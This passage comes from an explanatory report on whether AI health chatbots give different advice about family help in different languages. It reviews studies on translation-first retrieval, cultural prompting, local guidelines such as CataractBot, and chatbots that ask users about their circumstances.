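The models imitated anthropologists fairly well but greatly overestimated support for consistency in the other two professions. When they played medical professionals, they chose consistency most often in English (84%) and least often in German (69%), whereas the real American respondents were the least likely of the three medical groups to choose it.

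Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from the company Cohere, was especially inconsistent on whether language should affect an answer. Without a role to play, it chose adaptation in all 20 English runs and all 20 German runs, but consistency in all 20 Spanish runs.

Bui and colleagues think medical systems in use probably share the general preference for consistency. But a model that chooses consistency in a survey may still give different advice in Spanish and English, so its survey answers are weak evidence of how it would advise patients.

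### What did people in Latin America describe?

The Latin American workshops mentioned earlier show more fully what adaptation would involve. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight workshops held in May and June 2024, with 108 participants. Six were in Peru and Argentina, and two were for Latin American migrants in London and Cardiff. The London workshop was a pilot, so the analysis covers only the 97 participants in the other seven.

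Separate workshops for professionals and laypeople let patients speak without doctors in the room. Participants looked at simple drawings of people talking and made up stories about them, so they could draw on their own experience without revealing it. They later talked to a chatbot and discussed how such systems could help or cause harm.

In many of the stories, patients made health decisions with their families or depended on them for care and money. One participant in Lima said that clinics often refuse to see older people who come alone, and that staff ask them, "Don't you have children?" For these patients, advice to bring a relative may determine whether they see a doctor.

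Relatives could also keep people from getting care. A woman in Huancayo, in the Peruvian Andes, described wives who move in with their husbands' families, where older relatives see no need to give birth in a health centre. Another participant there said husbands and in-laws often don't let women go to the doctor. Health professionals said patients sometimes hide the truth because they don't want their families to find out. A chatbot that had learned only that Latin American families make decisions together might advise these women to consult the relatives who were stopping them.

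Money was the most prominent obstacle to care, followed by distance and shortages of medicines, doctors or appointments. Peters and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that recommends an electric air filter to an asthma patient whose windows have no glass and whose power often fails. The patient would see this as ignorance of her culture, although the problem is her housing and electricity supply.

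The drawings may have made families seem more important, since they showed groups of people and invited stories about relationships. Peters and colleagues also don't report how many participants described shared decisions, and they didn't compare the participants with people elsewhere. The workshops are good evidence of situations a model should be prepared for, but they don't show how likely a given Spanish speaker is to be in one.

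Peters and colleagues doubt that any system could learn every culture well enough to fit each person. They suggest that chatbots should instead show "humility and tolerance" and learn about users by talking to them.

### Same content, different wording

The compromise in the survey comments, to keep the medical content the same and adapt the communication, works well for some advice about family help. For example, a model can advise patients in every language to have somebody else put in their drops after eye surgery.

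The compromise works less well for deciding who should help. A district nurse may be an option in Britain, but a patient in Lima would need to know what is available there, so the content of the advice depends on the country. A model that changed only the wording could make the mistake that Bergamaschi and colleagues saw in the Gemini models, which used British terms with American medical criteria. Familiar terms might even make the wrong advice more convincing.

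Changes in wording can also alter the advice. "Ask your children to put in the drops" assumes that the patient has children nearby and is willing to tell them about the operation, while "ask someone you trust to put in the drops" does not. A model that used the first sentence in Spanish and the second in English would be giving different advice.

Answer length raises a similar problem. Dey and colleagues report that the Indian communities they worked with, where many people have limited literacy, preferred brief answers with clear next steps and warning signs. A short answer may be easier to follow, but the model must leave something out, and that could be the sentence about a helper.

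Advice to share a decision with relatives fits the compromise least well, because it is neither a medical fact that applies to everyone nor just a matter of tone. The patient's language and country don't show whether she wants her relatives involved. A model could ask in every language whether she wants anyone else to take part, and leave her relatives out of the decision if she says no.

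## Can the differences be reduced without stereotyping?

Asking users about their circumstances is probably the best way to give useful advice about help at home in any language, because the model has less to guess. Translating each question into English makes models more accurate, but it may remove useful advice about family along with the inconsistency between languages. Telling a model about the user's culture can make its answers feel more fitting, but it also makes stereotyping more likely. Giving it local guidelines makes its facts about treatment and services more accurate, but guidelines don't include who is at home with the user.

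### Translating into English first

CLARA, the system that Restrepo and colleagues proposed as a remedy, works in five steps:

1. It translates the question into English.
2. It estimates how certain it is of the translation and of the medical content.
3. It searches PubMed abstracts, 15 medical textbooks and Wikipedia for relevant passages, and looks up specialist terms in an eye-care dictionary.
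4. It reviews the passages, discards irrelevant ones and searches the web if it needs more, for up to five rounds.
5. If it still has nothing useful, it rewrites the question more clearly and returns to step 2.

Once it has enough information, it answers the English version of the question.

In step 3, CLARA gives each part of the question a weight that depends on how uncertain the translation was. It multiplies each weight by the similarity between that part and a passage, then adds the results to the passage's ordinary search score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ambiguous word has a weight of 0.7 and the rest of the question 0.3. If a passage has a similarity of 0.8 to the word and 0.3 to the rest, its extra score is:

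0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

A passage with similarities of 0.4 and 0.9 would get only 0.55, so CLARA favours the passage that may clear up the ambiguous word.

GPT-4's correct answers on the eye-care questions (%):

| Language | GPT-4 alone | Translation and chain of thought | CLARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.4 | 69.5 | 72.2 |
| Spanish | 65.2 | 67.0 | 70.7 |
| Portuguese | 61.6 | 68.2 | 71.8 |
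| French | 62.8 | 66.7 | 69.8 |
| Mandarin | 52.4 | 66.2 | 70.2 |
| Filipino | 51.8 | 61.6 | 67.1 |
| Hindi | 50.6 | 65.3 | 68.4 |

CLARA reduced the gap between Hindi and English from 12.8 points to 3.8. The simpler method in the middle column accounts for 14.7 of the 17.8 points that Hindi gained. But that method also raised the English score by 6.1 points, although English questions need no translation. Something other than translation, such as a better prompt, must have helped in English, and it may have helped in the other languages too.

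These results are now mainly of historical interest. They also measure only how often GPT-4 chose the right option, so CLARA's effect on family content is unknown. If GPT-4 left out family support when it reasoned in English, translating a Spanish question into English first would probably make it leave family support out of that answer too. The English and Spanish answers would then match, but a Spanish speaker who needed help with the drops would be worse off.

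### Telling the model about the user's culture

Developers can also add an instruction about the user's culture, a method called cultural prompting. Xie, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated Therapy Responses*, tested it on replies to Chinese American family carers. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, in Chinese, to consider the carers' Chinese background and use fitting language, values and communication styles. Thirty-six Chinese American participants then rated replies written with and without this instruction.

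With the instruction, GPT-4o's average rating for cultural relevance rose from 2.96 to 3.63 on a five-point scale. DeepSeek-V3's rose from 2.98 to 3.22, which could be due to chance. Nineteen participants liked GPT-4o's replies with the instruction best, while five preferred its replies without it. The carers' messages and all the prompts were in Chinese, so the instruction made GPT-4o's replies more culturally relevant than using Chinese alone did.

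GPT-4o replied twice to a carer who was struggling with a decision about her mother, once without the instruction and once with it. Without it, GPT-4o called the decision difficult and said it was normal to feel uncertain. With it, GPT-4o told her that her "sense of duty and filial piety are clear". Some carers would find this comforting, but a woman who is exhausted and considering a care home may hear it as a reminder that a good daughter would care for her mother at home.

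The test also favoured cultural prompting. Community partners wrote 144 messages, and Xie and colleagues kept 45 with rich cultural content. They left out, for example, a complaint that hospital bills caused headaches. That would have been a good test of stereotyping, because a model told to consider Chinese culture might talk about family duty when the carer needs help with money. Participants rated single replies, so the study doesn't show whether the instruction improved anyone's care.

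*Adapting communication styles in health chatbot using large language models* (Baik, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a related project by some of the same researchers, is about how a chatbot communicates with family carers from several cultures. Adapting how a chatbot communicates is safer than adapting its advice on whether relatives should make a decision.

Telling a model to answer as a native speaker can make its advice sound warmer but less practical. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family. In one version, they told each model to answer in English as a native speaker of, say, Korean. In the other, they asked the question in Korean and translated the model's Korean answer into English.

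Across 12 languages, the native-speaker persona produced more words about social ties and support, but its advice was less concrete, showed less consideration for other people's feelings, and gave less help with solving problems and planning what to do. When the models had to choose a course of action, the persona made them more likely to recommend confronting the other person and less likely to recommend a gentler approach, such as mediation.

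GPT-4o scored several of these qualities, translation may have changed the tone of some answers, and the questions weren't medical. Still, the result suggests that a persona could add kind words about family to advice on eye drops without making it clearer who should give the drops. Personas were also poor substitutes for real professionals in the survey by Bui and colleagues. On CCBench, GPT-5.2 often ignored the user's norms even when given an explicit list of them.

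Cultural labels can also affect medical judgments. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri found that combined cultural details lowered every model's accuracy. They also cite an analysis of more than 1.7 million AI-generated emergency recommendations, in which changing only details such as race, income or housing changed the advice. Patients described as Black, LGBTQIA+ or homeless were more likely to get an urgent rating or a recommendation for invasive tests, often without a clear medical reason.

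Naming the user's country is less risky than describing her culture, because the country determines the emergency number and the available services but implies nothing about her family. Naming the country may not be enough, though, since the Gemini models tested by Bergamaschi and colleagues sometimes applied American criteria to other countries.

### Using local guidelines

A more reliable way to localise facts is retrieval, in which a system finds relevant passages in chosen documents and gives them to the model along with the question. CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot from Microsoft Research and an Indian eye hospital, uses GPT-4 and documents written by the hospital's staff. Doctors check its medical answers, and hospital coordinators check answers on matters such as appointments. The paper *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a first trial with 55 participants,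 in which users said they trusted the system because experts checked its answers.

*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports a 24-week study of 154 patients and 164 attendants, the people who accompany patients. Staff rated 84.5% of the medical answers as accurate and complete. For all answers, the share rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four, as the hospital added the experts' corrections to its documents.

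Local experts don't always agree, though. One doctor approved advice to wait ten days after surgery before washing hair, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions ended up in the documents, so CataractBot gave patients different answers. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest storing each doctor's preferences separately, so that the advice would at least match that of the patient's own surgeon.

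CataractBot supports English, Hindi, Kannada, Tamil and Telugu, but about 87% of the messages were in English. It answered "I don't know" to 18.6% of questions in the four Indian languages because of problems with translation or speech recognition. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore recommend giving the model both the original question and its English translation. This is a sensible improvement on giving it only the translation, because the model still has the original wording if a word is mistranslated.

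Retrieval can make answers more consistent across languages if they all draw on the same documents, but any assumption in those documents will then appear in every language. Many of CataractBot's users were attendants, and some asked how to give eye drops. If the hospital's documents assume that each patient has an attendant, a patient who lives alone could get unsuitable advice in all five of the chatbot's languages.

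The choice of sources may matter less for general advice. *Acceptability of a Chatbot for Information and Advice on Dementia Caregiving* (Cheng, Ng and Wakui, 2024) compared two chatbots on 21 common questions from carers. One used a single programme's manual, and the other material from the World Health Organization and from American and British organisations. Both gave answers that fitted the carer's situation well, and the chatbot using the manual did only slightly better on questions related to mental health.

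### Training on locally written material

Training a model on local texts can teach it the words people use for symptoms and the customs they mention. *Designing Around Stigma* describes two Indian chatbots. The developers of one, on sexual and reproductive health, hired and trained married women to write material for it, while another team trained a menstrual health chatbot entirely on English data.

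Local writers still represent only part of the local population. Married women may know how their neighbours talk about contraception, but an unmarried teenager may need different advice and have more reason to keep it from her family. A model trained mostly on examples written by married women could learn to suggest talking to a husband.

There is little evidence on how much such training helps. In the Malaysian project with simulated patients, it barely raised the average score. Training is also harder to undo than retrieval. A hospital can delete a sentence from a document in minutes, but developers who find that a model has learned to assume that family will help must usually train it again and check that nothing else has changed.

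### Asking the user

A model can find out about help at home by asking. Suppose one patient writes, "How do I look after my eye after cataract surgery?" and another asks the same in Spanish: *¿Cómo me cuido el ojo después de la operación de cataratas?* The model could give both the same answer:

| Part of the answer | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Essential advice | Use the drops as prescribed. Contact the hospital immediately if you have severe pain or your sight gets worse quickly. | *Use las gotas según la receta. Contacte de inmediato con el hospital si tiene dolor intenso o si su visión empeora rápidamente.* |
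| Question | Do you have someone who can help with the drops this week? | *¿Tiene a alguien que pueda ayudarle con las gotas esta semana?* |
| Plan if yes | Ask them to check that one drop goes in and that the bottle doesn't touch your eye or lashes. | *Pídale que compruebe que cae una gota y que el frasco no toca el ojo ni las pestañas.* |
| Plan if no | Ask the clinic to watch you practise, and find out whether a nurse can visit. | *Pida en la clínica que le vean practicar y pregunte si puede visitarle una enfermera.* |

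The question doesn't assume that the English speaker lives alone or that the Spanish speaker has children nearby. "Someone" could be a daughter, a neighbour or a paid carer, so a patient who is hiding the operation from her relatives can choose somebody else. The question covers only practical help. A patient who had not yet decided to have the operation would need a separate question about whether she wanted anyone to help her decide. This second question makes sense in English too because, as Allen and colleagues point out, Western patients also tend to consult relatives and friends.

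The essential advice comes first because the patient may never reply. A model could also avoid the extra turn by giving both plans at once: "If someone can help, ask them to check the drop; if not, ask the clinic to watch you practise." This may be the better choice for a single question, but the answer would soon become too long if the model did the same for transport, money and poor eyesight.

### How many extra turns does asking take?

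Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 Americans discuss their own health questions with both standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and a chatbot that asks for missing details. Conversations averaged 4.51 turns with the chatbot that asked questions and 3.69 with standard Gemini.

All of the increase came from questions about the cause of a symptom, where the average rose from 3.29 turns to 4.96. On other subjects, such as treatment, conversations were about a turn shorter with the chatbot that asked (3.43 compared with 4.44), though this could be chance. Advice on eye drops is about treatment, so asking about a helper may add little time overall.

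Participants found the chatbot that asked questions more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they had no clear preference about which to use next time. The two chatbots had different screen layouts, which may have affected the ratings. In an earlier version, the questions appeared at varying points in long answers, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. A question about a helper should therefore be short and easy to find.

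Details about the user can also reveal medical risks. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored real conversations from four countries with and without a health profile built from the user's chats, and found that scoring without the profile missed some risks. The scoring instructions also differed in other ways, so the profile may not explain the whole difference. A chatbot that remembers such details could ask fewer questions, but it should still check whether a person who helped the user last year is available this week.

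### Do models ask without being told to?

Standard Gemini 2.5 Flash asked no question in 90.1% of its first replies, and only 8.0% contained a specific clarifying question. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones may ask more often. Telling a model to ask may not be enough. Sayres and colleagues cite a study in which such an instruction made performance worse, but they got better results by combining instructions with further training.

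Some developers build the questions into their chatbots for carers. *Assessment-Before-Intervention* (Lim, Tang and Chang, 2026) describes a Taiwanese system for people who look after relatives with dementia. The system assesses the patient's behaviour and the carer's emotional state before it gives advice. The paper contrasts this with chatbots that advise straight away.

Developers would also need to check that a model's questions appear equally often in each language. If a question about a helper appeared in Spanish but not in English, the original difference would reappear in the questions. The Google study took place only in the United States and did not compare languages.

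A model must also be able to use the reply. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) tested models in simulated consultations and found that they often failed to follow up when a patient's answer was unclear. If the eye patient replied, "My son might be able to come", a good follow-up would be to ask who could help on the days he can't. CataractBot could not even connect a patient's reply to the earlier question. When hospital staff asked a patient for missing details and the patient replied, it answered "I don't know" again.
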